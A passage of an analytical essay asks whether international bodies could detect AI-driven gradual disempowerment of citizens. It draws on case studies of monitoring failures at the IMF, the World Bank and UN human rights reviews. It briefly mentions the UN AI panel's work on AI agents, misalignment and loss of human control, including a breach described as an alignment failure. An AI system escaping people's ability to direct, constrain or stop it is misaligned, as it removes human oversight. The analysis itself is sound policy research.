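The panel cannot require anyone to give it information. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it can draw only on what others have already measured. If no researcher has tracked how a country's government responds to public opinion, for example, the panel cannot assess it.

Bodies that examine individual countries have stronger rights to information. The International Monetary Fund's Articles of Agreement require members to supply figures such as national income, trade and prices. The Articles do not require a government to show how often it acts on the public's wishes, and few governments would have that information.

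These data could get worse even if governments conceal nothing, because statistical offices tend to count what governments need to know. A government that relies on taxes from wages needs detailed figures on jobs and household income. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies instead, it would mostly need those companies' accounts, and it might cut its labour force survey to save money. International reviewers would then receive less information about the people who were losing influence.

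Governments depend on companies for information about AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. A monitoring body that relied on those governments would get the data third-hand. The panel also expects AI's economic and social effects to remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistics and developers give them more access.

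Tucker and colleagues object that the panel relies on the kind of evidence it criticises, including benchmark scores from developers and people close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. The July report does warn that the evidence on AI's economic effects comes mostly from rich countries and large firms. That bias is less of a problem for detecting early signs of disempowerment in rich countries than for setting the baseline a reviewer would use to judge poorer ones.

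### Approval of the text

Governments approve the summaries for policymakers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, which Tucker and colleagues regard as the panel's most serious independence problem. Because the IPCC seeks consensus, a few determined delegations can hold up a sentence until the others agree to soften it. The argument that monitors would fail only if many members changed in the same period may therefore not hold where a text needs consensus. A handful of changed members might be enough, if they were willing to object openly.

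The IPCC accepts this risk because governments find it harder to dismiss a summary that they have approved. Governments also help set the IPCC's questions and review its drafts, but experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. This involvement slows the work, and each cycle of IPCC reports takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. Governments can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but they cannot edit its reports. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

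If a finding about disempowerment were softened, that would probably happen inside the panel. The July report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel has not said how many objections it takes to remove a sentence.

### What the panel has published

The July report contains several parts of the argument for gradual disempowerment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that a shift of income from labour to capital could cause fiscal problems for countries that rely on taxing labour. It describes one scenario of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold while workers' share of income falls from about 60% towards zero. It also warns that AI gives governments and businesses the ability to monitor whole populations, and that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture".

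The panel does not connect these points to governments' dependence on their citizens. On tax, it asks how states will raise money if gains shift to capital, but not whether a state that solved this problem would still have a reason to listen to its citizens. Its discussion of surveillance and democracy is mainly about rights, manipulation and the abuse of power. Serious problems in all these areas could get worse even in a country whose government still depended on its people.

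The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" in both of its publications to mean people losing control of AI systems. Its July report applies the phrase to AI agents, which can act with little supervision. Its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, followed in September and discussed the Hugging Face breach. In announcing the brief, the panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A government could ignore its citizens completely without meeting that definition if its AI obeyed every order. The announcement does not mention citizens' influence over their governments.

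The July report's list of evidence gaps comes closest to the subject. The panel acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how people's individual dealings with AI add up to effects on civic participation and social cohesion. It adds that existing studies capture snapshots "but not the cumulative trajectory". That fairly describes what a reviewer would lack when trying to detect a slow loss of influence, although the panel is writing about the effects of using AI, not about what governments need.

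Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's September brief treats the breach mainly as a failure to align a model, when it was also a failure of corporate oversight. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a related complaint about the July report's definition of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but the panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them.

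Salvaggio attributes this partly to the outlook of the panel's other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about AI acting in ways its designers do not expect. That explanation is speculative, since the OECD itself dropped "human-defined" in 2023 and 40 people produced the panel's text. The omission matters whatever its cause, because anyone looking for gradual disempowerment has to ask who sets a system's objectives.

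The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could still take up the subject. It has suggested a future brief on legal and judicial systems, which could cover the loss of officials' discretion. Its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.

### Whether the panel is independent

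The panel's defenders point to its rules. Members serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Governments do not approve the text. The United Nations describes the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". Microsoft and Sberbank employ some of them, so the description seems accurate for those members only if it refers to their role on the panel.

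Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel has asserted its independence without demonstrating it. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep doing so after appointment, but it does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. The panel had not published them by the time of the July report. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues also asked how the panel chose its topics, and noted that its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent members.

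They say explicitly that this is not evidence of capture. They disclose their own connection to the subject: Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Some governments that support the panel have made a similar request. According to the United Nations, the United Kingdom's representative used the vote on the panel's membership to ask the members to agree how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures.

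No government can strike out the panel's findings, which gives it a real advantage over the IPCC, as its defenders say. But its critics are right that outsiders cannot see how it chooses its subjects or manages its donors. For gradual disempowerment, the choice of subjects matters more at present, because the panel has not looked for it and so has no findings that governments would need to strike out. The omission may be innocent, since the panel had three months to cover all of AI and most research on disempowerment is recent and theoretical.

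### Three other bodies

Other bodies depend on governments in different ways. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in 2024. The IMF monitors countries mainly through regular consultations with its members.

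| | UN Scientific Panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | Council of Europe AI convention | IMF country surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assembly resolution, open to review in 2027–28; no military AI | Summit agreement; risks of general-purpose AI | Treaty that states choose to join; exemption for national security | Founding treaty; economic policy |
| Money | Existing UN resources, three governments, one foundation | UK government supports the secretariat | Council of Europe budget, plus payments from other parties | Mostly income from lending and investments |
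| People | 40 experts whom the Assembly appoints | Independent writers under a chair; government nominees advise | Representatives of the parties | Permanent staff; a board that members choose |
| Data | Existing research | Existing research; comments from companies and others | Reports from the parties | Figures that members must supply; talks with officials and others |
| Approval of text | None by governments | None by governments; the chair decides | Parties' representatives agree recommendations | Staff write the report; the country must consent to publication |

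The first two columns are less independent than they look, because Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel's July report repeatedly cites the safety report. Overlap is natural in a small field, and the two bodies would be unlikely to yield to pressure from the same government. But if Bengio and the experts around him underestimated gradual disempowerment, both reports might miss it.

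The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to addressing AI disempowerment. Its parties must take steps to protect democratic processes from AI, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. But the parties report on their own compliance, and their representatives then discuss it with one another. A government could truthfully report that it had labelled deepfakes and kept its consultations open, while having less and less reason to act on the replies.

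The IMF is the best protected of the four against a few members changing their minds. It does not depend on annual donations, its staff owe their duty to the Fund alone, and members can amend its founding treaty only with 85% of the votes. Its reviewers also see tax and wage figures that could show a government becoming less dependent on its workers. But they use those figures to judge whether a country's finances are sound, and large, steady revenue from AI companies might make them look sounder. If the staff did describe the change as a loss of public influence, the IMF could publish the report only with that government's consent.

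## Whether governments would want to be told

The IMF's rule that a country must consent to publication matters only if its government would refuse. A government that gains from needing its citizens less has a reason to keep a finding of disempowerment quiet, whichever body makes it.

In the imaginary country with the closed hospitals, a report explaining why ministers could ignore voters would help the opposition. It might also persuade people to demand their leverage back, for example through a law that reserved police work for humans. Ministers could try to block the report by refusing access or consent, or ask for softer wording. If both failed, they could ignore the report.

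Not every government would respond like this. Ministers eventually leave office and become ordinary citizens, and opposition parties expect to govern. A finance minister whose budget depends on a few AI companies may resent them and welcome an outside report that strengthens the case for regulating them. The balance of these motives would depend partly on how well the government understood its own position.

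### Hiding it, missing it, or seeing it only in rivals

A government that hides its citizens' loss of power knows what that loss means. For example, its finance ministry has worked out that a strike would barely reduce revenue, its interior ministry knows that 50 loyal officers can contain a protest, and the cabinet doesn't want outsiders to connect the two facts. But to hide it, someone has to refuse a request, change a sentence or withhold a document, and any of these may leave a trace or offend an official who later talks.

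A government that has not noticed disempowerment would not try to hide it. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that runs largely on AI to look efficient and even benevolent, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. They also think politicians may come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, so ministers could lose influence along with voters. A government unaware of this would answer a reviewer's questions honestly and hand over whatever data it had. It might also convince the reviewer that nothing was wrong, because its officials would believe what they said.

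A government might also see disempowerment in rival countries but not at home. It would call a rival's automated policing a tool of repression but describe its own as a public service. It would give reviewers plenty of evidence about other countries and none about itself.

No monitoring body has yet had to report gradual disempowerment, so the best available evidence is how these bodies have handled other findings their members disliked.

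### The IMF and its most powerful members

The IMF missed a serious problem in its richest members before the financial crisis of 2007–08, although nobody had to hide it. In 2011, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why the staff had given no clear warning, drawing on interviews with officials in member countries and a survey of IMF staff.

Evaluators found that IMF staff largely agreed with American, British and other rich-country authorities that those countries' financial systems were sound. Staff were uncomfortable challenging central banks that had better access to banking data and employed many highly qualified economists, which the evaluators called "perhaps a case of intellectual capture". Teams reviewing rich countries usually received the information they requested, but the IMF ignored or misread much of what was available. It raised the alarm in some emerging economies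 where it had less data, so a lack of data was not the main reason it failed to do so in rich countries.

Fear also had an effect. Many staff members believed they could criticise the largest shareholders only up to a point, and one said, "you're owned by these governments". Staff expected their managers to side with a government in a dispute, and several senior people thought strong dissent could end a career. Governments rarely asked the IMF to replace members of a review team, but staff across the organisation knew it had happened.

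IMF staff who worked on the United States reported no overt pressure to change their message. In some other large, rich countries, officials pushed for milder criticism, and one staff member described the concluding meetings as negotiations over language. Teams were more comfortable giving blunt assessments to smaller countries. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded that political constraints had not been a major factor, with the possible exception of self-censorship, but acknowledged that its ranking of the causes was subjective.

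Disempowerment might go undetected even if ministers never blocked anything. A small team visiting the government with the world's most advanced AI would meet officials who understood the systems far better than the team did. IMF staff were in a similar position with central bankers. Reviewers have also been most reluctant to contradict the rich countries where disempowerment is likely to start.

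Staff may prefer to blame a failure on pressure from above, but there is also statistical evidence of bias that does not depend on their memories. Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, compared the IMF's forecasts for up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005 with what later happened. They subtracted actual inflation from forecast inflation, so a negative error means the IMF forecast too little inflation, which flatters the country's government. They measured a country's closeness to the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, by how often it voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly.

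Forecast errors before elections depended on how often a country voted with the United States, the largest shareholder. For a country that did so 95% of the time, the highest share in the data, a full pre-election year moved the error by −5.3 percentage points. For a country at the lowest share, 10%, it moved the error by +5.2 points. The coefficients imply that an approaching election had no effect on forecasts for a country that voted with the United States slightly more than half the time. Countries that usually voted with the United States therefore tended to get flattering forecasts before elections, while those that rarely did tended to get gloomy ones.

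The result has weaknesses. The −5.3 estimate just misses conventional statistical significance, although the overall relationship between voting and pre-election error is significant. The size of a country's own economy did not reliably predict better treatment. Forecasts of growth in poorer countries were too pessimistic on average, so the IMF was not simply flattering everyone. Dreher and colleagues could not observe whether governments had applied pressure or staff had anticipated it.

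This bias in inflation forecasts was detectable only because the actual figures arrived a year or so later. If a reviewer judged that citizens still had a good deal of influence, no later figure would prove the judgement wrong, so nobody could calculate whether allies had been judged more kindly than opponents.

### How the World Bank changed a ranking

The World Bank used to publish *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of how easy each country's rules made it to run a company. In October 2017, a draft placed China 85th, down from 78th the year before. When the Bank published the report at the end of the month, China was 78th again.

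The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Bank was negotiating with its members for more capital while senior Chinese officials complained that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. Aides to the Bank's president had staff test the effect of adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. A small group of managers then looked for items open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them in China's favour, which returned China to 78th.

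The investigators concluded that Georgieva and the president's office had put pressure on staff. Georgieva, who by then led the IMF, said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings, the Press Herald reported. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and said the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role. Machen and colleagues did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct, and noted that governments often took a keen and legitimate interest in their rankings.

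Staff also altered the 2020 edition, raising Saudi Arabia's score so that it overtook Jordan as the most improved country. The investigators found no evidence that the president's office or the board was involved. The alterations hurt Azerbaijan, which would have been among the ten most improved countries with correct data, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

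The managers who changed China's score did it through judgments on which experts could disagree, such as how much credit to give a Chinese law on secured lending, rather than by inventing a law or a tax. An assessment of public influence would consist almost entirely of such judgments, because nobody has calibrated a scale for it. Someone could therefore raise a country's score without writing anything clearly false.

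The manipulation came to light through the Bank's own staff rather than its members. After employees reported irregularities internally in June 2020, the World Bank paused the next edition and ordered reviews and audits. It corrected the rankings that December. In the World Bank's *Statement on release of investigation into data irregularities in doing business* (2021), the board said it had authorised publication of the lawyers' report. The Bank also discontinued *Doing Business*, so governments that had disliked their rankings would no longer be ranked.

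### Lenient reviewers and compliant observers

In the UN's periodic human rights reviews, governments write the findings, so a country under review can try to influence the reviewers directly. *Be My Friendly Reviewers* (Lu 2024) tested whether China's development finance bought it milder treatment, using 90,938 recommendations from three rounds of reviews between 2008 and 2021.

A reviewing delegation has 45 seconds to speak, so it can be lenient without lying by choosing a harmless subject. Thailand, for example, encouraged China to continue its efforts to end discrimination against people with disabilities. Lu scored each recommendation 70% on how sensitive its topic was to China and 30% on how much action it demanded, then combined these scores with the number of recommendations to measure each country's harshness towards China. The average harshness score was 1.9.

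Countries that had received more Chinese finance beforehand gave milder reviews. An extra $2,765 per person (one standard deviation) was associated with a 0.35 drop in harshness, enough to move an average reviewer into the most lenient third. But countries whose reviews of other states emphasized very different rights from those China emphasized stayed critical even when they received Chinese money. Most of these were liberal democracies, though the group also included Brazil, Chile and Romania. The finance mattered most for countries with no strong commitment either way.

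Lu takes this as evidence that principles can withstand money. That may be right, but few of the committed critics received large sums, so their resistance has not been severely tested. The tactic still seems to work on many other countries. At China's fourth review, a significant number of countries made tame statements and many praised its record, according to China Digital Times. Lu scores governance and public services among the least sensitive topics, so a delegation reviewing the country with the closed hospitals could recommend better online consultation, and both governments would be content.

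Influence can also take the form of bribes. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe is made up of national parliamentarians and monitors how states meet their human rights commitments. In January 2013, it voted down a resolution on political prisoners in Azerbaijan, a member state. The Assembly later set up an independent inquiry into corruption among its own members. In 2018, the three investigators reported that they strongly suspected some current and former members of corrupt activity in Azerbaijan's favour. Their report does not show that bribes decided the vote.

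Another method is to invite more monitors, as Azerbaijan did for its 2020 parliamentary election. Ten groups observed it. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) published a 42-page report concluding that the laws and political environment had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, published a ten-page report calling the election competitive, open and free.

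Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), in *Zombies Ahead*, studied how common such obliging observers have become. They examined 1,067 national elections from 2000 to 2020, excluding long-established rich democracies, and identified 141 monitoring groups. They define a low-quality monitor, or "zombie", as one neither willing nor able to report fraud. Because they could not observe willingness directly, they checked whether a group had signed an international declaration of principles for observers and whether it usually published final reports of more than a few pages. Low-quality monitors attended about 23% of the elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020, while the number of elections that high-quality groups observed hardly changed.

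Bush and colleagues found only limited evidence that a country's own political system predicts whether it invites these monitors. Closer ties to Russia and membership of mostly autocratic regional organisations were better predictors. Democratic South Africa, for example, has hosted observers from the Southern African Development Community, whose member states do not let it publish its final reports. A government could therefore end up with a compliant monitor because of its alliances, even if it had nothing to hide.

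An honest monitor can still publish if a government also uses a compliant one, but the public then hears two verdicts and may not know which body to trust. *Blaming the Refs*, a draft study of how governments respond to critical election observers, distinguishes this tactic from direct attacks on a monitor's credibility. With either tactic, the critical report stands, but the government tries to weaken its effect.

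Governments can also change their behaviour to suit the test. The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?* summarises a study of 944 elections between 1990 and 2007, which found that high-quality monitoring was associated with later declines in the rule of law. In Armenia, observers condemned fraud in the 2003 elections. Before the 2007 elections, the president and his allies encouraged biased media coverage and pressed government employees to campaign for them, and the observers judged the elections acceptable. Part of the association may arise because observers go to countries whose institutions are already in trouble. Still, a body that measured disempowerment by counting human officials could expect some governments to keep the officials but hand their decisions to AI.

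### How far the members have changed

A government can suppress a finding more easily if most other members also want it suppressed. *Weathering the Storm?* (Debre and Sommerer, 2023) examined whether autocratisation, a move away from democracy, had transformed the membership of 73 international organisations up to 2020. It used scores from V-Dem, a research project that rates countries' democracy largely through expert judgements.

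Only four of the 73 organisations lost a democratic majority between 2011 and 2020: the Southern African Development Community, the World Tourism Organization, the International Coffee Organization and CABI, an organisation for agricultural science. Two of these had not had a stable majority in the decade before. The number of organisations whose average democracy score was falling rose from 16 in the earlier decade to 62 in the later one, but the average fall was only about three percentage points.

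That is strong evidence against the claim that states which no longer answer to their citizens already control the bodies that would report this. It also helps explain the mixed record described above, in which pressure softened some findings but other members, staff or observers kept reporting.

However, fourteen more organisations came close to losing their democratic majorities, including the UN, where 50.9% of members were democracies in 2020, and the IMF, with 51.8%. The data stop in 2020, and V-Dem counted a record 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2022.

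A majority of democratic members does not protect an organisation that decides by unanimity, because any one member can block a decision. Seven organisations, including NATO, the OECD and the European Union, had only democratic members in 2010 but no longer did in 2020. Every EU member was a liberal democracy in 2000, with competitive elections and strong protection of rights, but only two-thirds were in 2020. Some of that fall probably reflects the EU's enlargement from 15 members to 27.

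A count of members also doesn't measure power at the IMF, where votes depend largely on the size of a member's economy. When Dreher and colleagues wrote, the United States had about 17% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needed 85%. Today this rule gives rich democracies more weight than the 51.8% would imply. But if their governments were the first to stop needing their citizens, the same rule would favour those governments.

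V-Dem's electoral index has a more basic limit. Like the democracy scores in the oil studies, it rates institutions, so the country with the closed hospitals would score well. A democratic majority might still vote against a report that those institutions no longer gave citizens much influence.

Debre and Sommerer also found that the organisations had not lost formal powers, although they were gaining new ones more slowly. Governments that are becoming more autocratic have reason to dislike strong international bodies, but rewriting a founding treaty usually takes consensus or difficult ratification votes at home, which may explain why the powers survived. Governments have resisted in other ways. Members of a left-wing Latin American alliance cut their payments to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, for example, and populist parties have joined forces in the Council of Europe's assembly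 to divert attention from human rights.

### When monitors named a member

Some monitors have reported what a member government did not want to hear. In February 2013, the IMF's board censured Argentina for failing to correct its inaccurate inflation and output figures, its first censure of any member. Private economists had been estimating inflation at more than twice the official rate. The government fined some of them, so opposition members of Congress began publishing the estimates.

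Argentina was an easier target than the countries that IMF staff had been afraid to criticise. It held less than 1% of the votes, and it had repaid its IMF loans in 2006. Dreher and colleagues found signs that countries owing more to the IMF received rosier inflation forecasts, as if the IMF were protecting its own lending, but it had no loans to Argentina to protect. Staff could also use the private estimates instead of the government's number.

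Prices are easy to check independently. An economist can collect them in shops or online, and anyone can compare the results with the official index. A reviewer would need a similar independent measure of citizens' influence to contradict a government that said it was listening to them. Argentina's treatment of its economists is a reason to collect that measure in more than one country.

The censure alone did not produce accurate statistics. A new government took office in December 2015 and rebuilt the statistical office, and the IMF lifted the censure the following year.

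European bodies have also criticised members openly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, formally warned in December 2017 of a clear risk of a serious breach of the rule of law in Poland, and the European Parliament did the same for Hungary in September 2018. Both governments rejected the criticism but could not stop it, because the Commission and the Parliament did not need their consent. The evidence was also public, since many of the disputed measures were laws, including some that changed how judges were appointed or disciplined.

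Other member governments disagreed with Poland and Hungary, which helped the criticism survive. But a government can lose its EU voting rights, the strongest penalty, only if all the others agree that there has been a serious and persistent breach, and Debre and Sommerer note that the backsliding governments protected each other. EU bodies therefore detected the problem but could not impose that penalty. The warnings still reached Polish voters, who removed their government in October 2023. An equally clear warning might change much less in a state that no longer needed its citizens.

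In these cases, the critics had evidence the government did not control, they could publish without its approval, and the government had too few powerful allies to stop them. Staff reviewing the large economies before 2008 had plenty of data, but they doubted their managers would support them. The first governments to stop needing their citizens would probably be more like the governments of those large economies than like Argentina's.

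### Rivals as witnesses

Rivalry between states could make up for some of this weakness, since a powerful government that its allies will not criticise usually has enemies who will. Governments also notice different things about the same country. At the UN human rights review of the United States, Asian and African states raised racial discrimination while Latin American and Caribbean states emphasised migrants' rights, according to Pew Research Center's *Countries have different priorities when they review each other's human rights records*. Rivals might notice, for example, that a country's security forces had stopped recruiting from the general population, which its own officials would regard as a minor staffing matter.

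A government accused by a rival can dismiss the evidence as hostile, and other governments may do the same. In October 2022, the United States and its allies asked the UN Human Rights Council to take up alleged abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities in China's Xinjiang region. The Council voted 19 to 17 against, with 11 abstentions. The votes largely followed existing alignments. Lu found that countries that had been harsh on China in its most recent periodic review mostly voted in favour, while those that had been milder mostly voted against or abstained.

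Rival governments also prefer accusations that do not apply to themselves. A government with no detention camps could denounce mass detention abroad without embarrassment, but it would find it harder to complain that a rival no longer needed tax revenue from workers while its own finance ministry was trying to reach the same position.

The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe also pushes states to copy one another. If some states hold back to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies could end up in the states where citizens have the least. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and colleagues' argument that, among competing states, "what is effective becomes mandatory". An intelligence service that discovered how a rival had automated its ministries might therefore advise its own prime minister to do the same, without telling the UN.

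The same competition gives other governments a reason to want accurate monitoring. A government may prefer to keep people in its army and ministries but fear that its rivals are replacing theirs. It could keep its people more safely if a trusted body could tell it whether its rivals were doing the same, and it might accept inspection in return. Kulveit and colleagues say that limits on AI's influence will be much less effective unless many countries adopt them, and without monitoring, each country would have to take the others' word. This shared interest is a better basis for cooperation than accusation, because the government asking for the information needs it to be true.

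Such a government would still weigh the risk of being named in the report. Suppose being named would do it five times as much harm as learning the truth about its rivals would do it good. It should then support the monitor only while its chance of being named is below 20%. As more governments automated, that chance would rise and support would fall, though being one of many named states might also do less harm.

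The best time to give a monitor the power to publish without governments' consent is early, while most governments still expect its findings to be about other countries. The monitor might then keep that power even if governments later stop supporting it, since organisations whose members have become more autocratic have so far kept their formal authority.

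## Whether the change could be seen at all

Even if governments let a monitoring body publish without their consent, and every minister answered its questions honestly, reviewers would still need evidence that changes when a country's citizens lose influence. Much of what they now collect might look the same as before, and some of it might look better.

### Good scores in a changed country

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators rate over 200 economies each year on six aspects of government. They combine 35 existing sources, including household and firm surveys and expert assessments. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines each indicator. The table applies these definitions to the imaginary country with the closed rural hospitals, assuming that automated government runs as smoothly as Kulveit and colleagues think it could.

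| Indicator | What it covers | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and accountability | Choosing the government, access to information, oversight bodies, the media | Little change: elections are honest and oversight boards still meet |
| Political stability | How secure the government is against violent or unconstitutional challenge | Rises, because software predicts unrest |
| Government effectiveness | Public services, the civil service, policymaking | Rises overall, though not in the villages that lost a hospital |
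| Regulatory quality | Policies that help private business | Rises, because ministries issue permits faster |
| Rule of law | Contracts, police, courts, crime | Rises as crime falls |
| Control of corruption | Private gain from public power, including capture of the state by elites | Unclear: officials take fewer bribes, but AI companies have more leverage |

Four of the six scores might rise, and none would clearly fall. The corruption indicator is the most likely to give a warning, but a drop in everyday bribery could cancel out any growing worry about the companies. Jiang and colleagues intend the indicators as an early signal of where to look more closely, so a country that had just risen on four of them would be a low priority for closer examination.

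Surveys could still detect the change if people noticed it. Jiang and colleagues point out that perceptions can reveal a gap between what the law promises and what happens. Voters who had changed their government twice and still had no hospital might well tell a pollster that elections make no difference. But disappointed voters say much the same in democracies where elections matter a great deal.

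### Small, legal steps

Assessors already struggle with a similar problem in democratic backsliding, in which leaders weaken the institutions that limit their power. Observers could identify when a coup happened and who led it. *Unchecking Power and Capturing Courts* (Satterthwaite, Sydow and Polk, 2024) describes how elected leaders now more often use steps that look legal and are hard to notice because they are gradual. For example, a government might take control of judicial appointments or narrow the cases that a court can hear.

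Margaret Satterthwaite is also the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert who monitors the subject worldwide. Between her appointment in 2022 and September 2024, she sent more than 200 communications to governments and others but made official visits to only three countries. At that rate, visiting every UN member would take more than a century. A monitor who can visit so few countries needs other people to report problems. During backsliding, dismissed judges and prosecuted lawyers can do this. But a ministry that replaces retiring clerks with software dismisses nobody, so there may be no victim to write to the UN.

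State capture, in which a person or group gets public institutions to serve its private interests, is a closer match because the law often stays in place. Indonesia requires coal companies to sell some of their output at home at a set price, to protect the electricity supply. *State Capture* (Saunders and Malone, 2025) cites research suggesting that the industry's influence may explain why the penalties are low enough for companies to ignore the rule easily. A reviewer checking for a rule, a regulator and a penalty would find all three.

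Saunders and Malone list warning signs of capture, such as nepotism, officials taking jobs at the companies they regulated, and governments taking control of the process for amending the constitution. They warn that these signs can be hard to tell from hard-fought politics, and that the point at which influence becomes capture varies by country. Most of the signs also point to someone abusing their position. In gradual disempowerment there may be no such person, because every minister and manager might sincerely be trying to improve services.

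Investigators with enough power can uncover hidden capture. The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala, which the UN and the Guatemalan government set up by treaty in 2006, helped get a former president indicted and more than a dozen corrupt judges removed. It could do this because bribery and fraud are crimes that leave evidence. A similar commission sent to the country with the closed hospitals could question everyone involved and find that nobody had broken a law.

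Scholars who measure democracy disagree about whether it has recently declined. In 2023, the political scientists Little and Meng argued that factual indicators showed little sign of a worldwide decline, and that the experts who rate countries had become more pessimistic. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, replied that today's leaders mostly erode things that are hard to observe, such as judicial independence and press freedom, and rely less on blunt methods like stuffing ballot boxes. They were defending their own data, since one of them directs the V-Dem Institute.

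Knutsen and colleagues compared Little and Meng's index with V-Dem's for 1980 to 2020. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the correlation was 0.56 among the less democratic countries and 0.16 among the more democratic ones. Factual counts and expert judgement therefore agree less in the countries where citizens have more influence to lose. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng accept that both explanations may be partly true.

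Whether reviewers can detect a change also depends on how far back they compare. V-Dem's scores show no clear global trend from one year to the next, but between 2012 and 2022 they clearly fell in 32 countries and rose in 11. Suppose citizens' influence in a country falls by one point a year on a 100-point scale, and reviewers can only be confident about changes of more than eight points. If they compare each year only with the one before, they will never find a significant change, even after a loss of 30 points, whereas a comparison with ten years earlier will show one as soon as they have ten years of data.

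Experts can detect rapid change. V-Dem cut the United States' score for liberal democracy by 24% for 2025 alone, which moved the country from 20th to 51st place out of 179. Its researchers cited a rapid concentration of power in the presidency and attacks on courts, the press and civil liberties. This change was sudden and public, and it had many opponents to describe it. But the scores for American elections did not change, because V-Dem evaluates them only in national election years, and the next national elections were the November 2026 midterms.

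### No agreed healthy level

With good historical records, a reviewer could tell that citizens' influence had fallen, but would still have to decide how much influence citizens ought to have and whether the fall mattered. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that, for many of the systems they discuss, there is no external reference point for measuring how well the system serves people.

Arms inspectors have often had something physical to measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that experts built a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Any trained inspector could repeat the measurement and get the same result.

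Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of influence over the state, including the complexity of legislation (a rough guide to whether people can understand it), the role of AI in policymaking and the security forces, and how much traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. Each could show a trend, but none has an obvious danger level. Tax codes were too complex for most people to understand long before AI, and a longer law may protect more people. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

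Sienicki and Sienicki add that any score for human agency involves a judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Suppose city and rural voters each start with 50 points of influence out of 100, and ten years later city voters have 80 and rural voters have 20. The average across the two groups is still 50, so a reviewer who reports only the average will find no change, while one who looks at rural voters separately will find a severe loss. Both findings would be accurate, and a government could reasonably prefer the average.

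Some indicators could mean opposite things. Sahoo suggests tracking how often people challenge an AI system's recommendations, because a falling rate may mean that they are losing the ability to do so. It may also mean that the recommendations have improved. Sahoo also warns that a government could gain credit for opening a public register of complaints even though AI systems review the complaints and almost none succeed.

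### When every country changes together

Without an agreed standard, reviewers can compare a country with its neighbours, and peer review depends on this comparison. A delegation from a state where people still decide which places get a hospital would probably think it strange if another country's ministry left that decision to AI.

The competition between states that Kulveit and colleagues describe could remove the contrast between countries. Fujimoto and Benz expect the same pressure on armed forces, where commanders may come to think it irresponsible to keep human operators when machines are faster and cheaper. If most governments reason like this, the visiting delegation will come from a country with the same kind of ministry and see nothing unusual.

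Democratic backsliding has not removed the contrast in this way, because countries are still moving in different directions. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* classed nearly a quarter of states as becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18, including Brazil and Poland, as becoming more democratic. It counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of that year, so a reviewer can still find examples of both.

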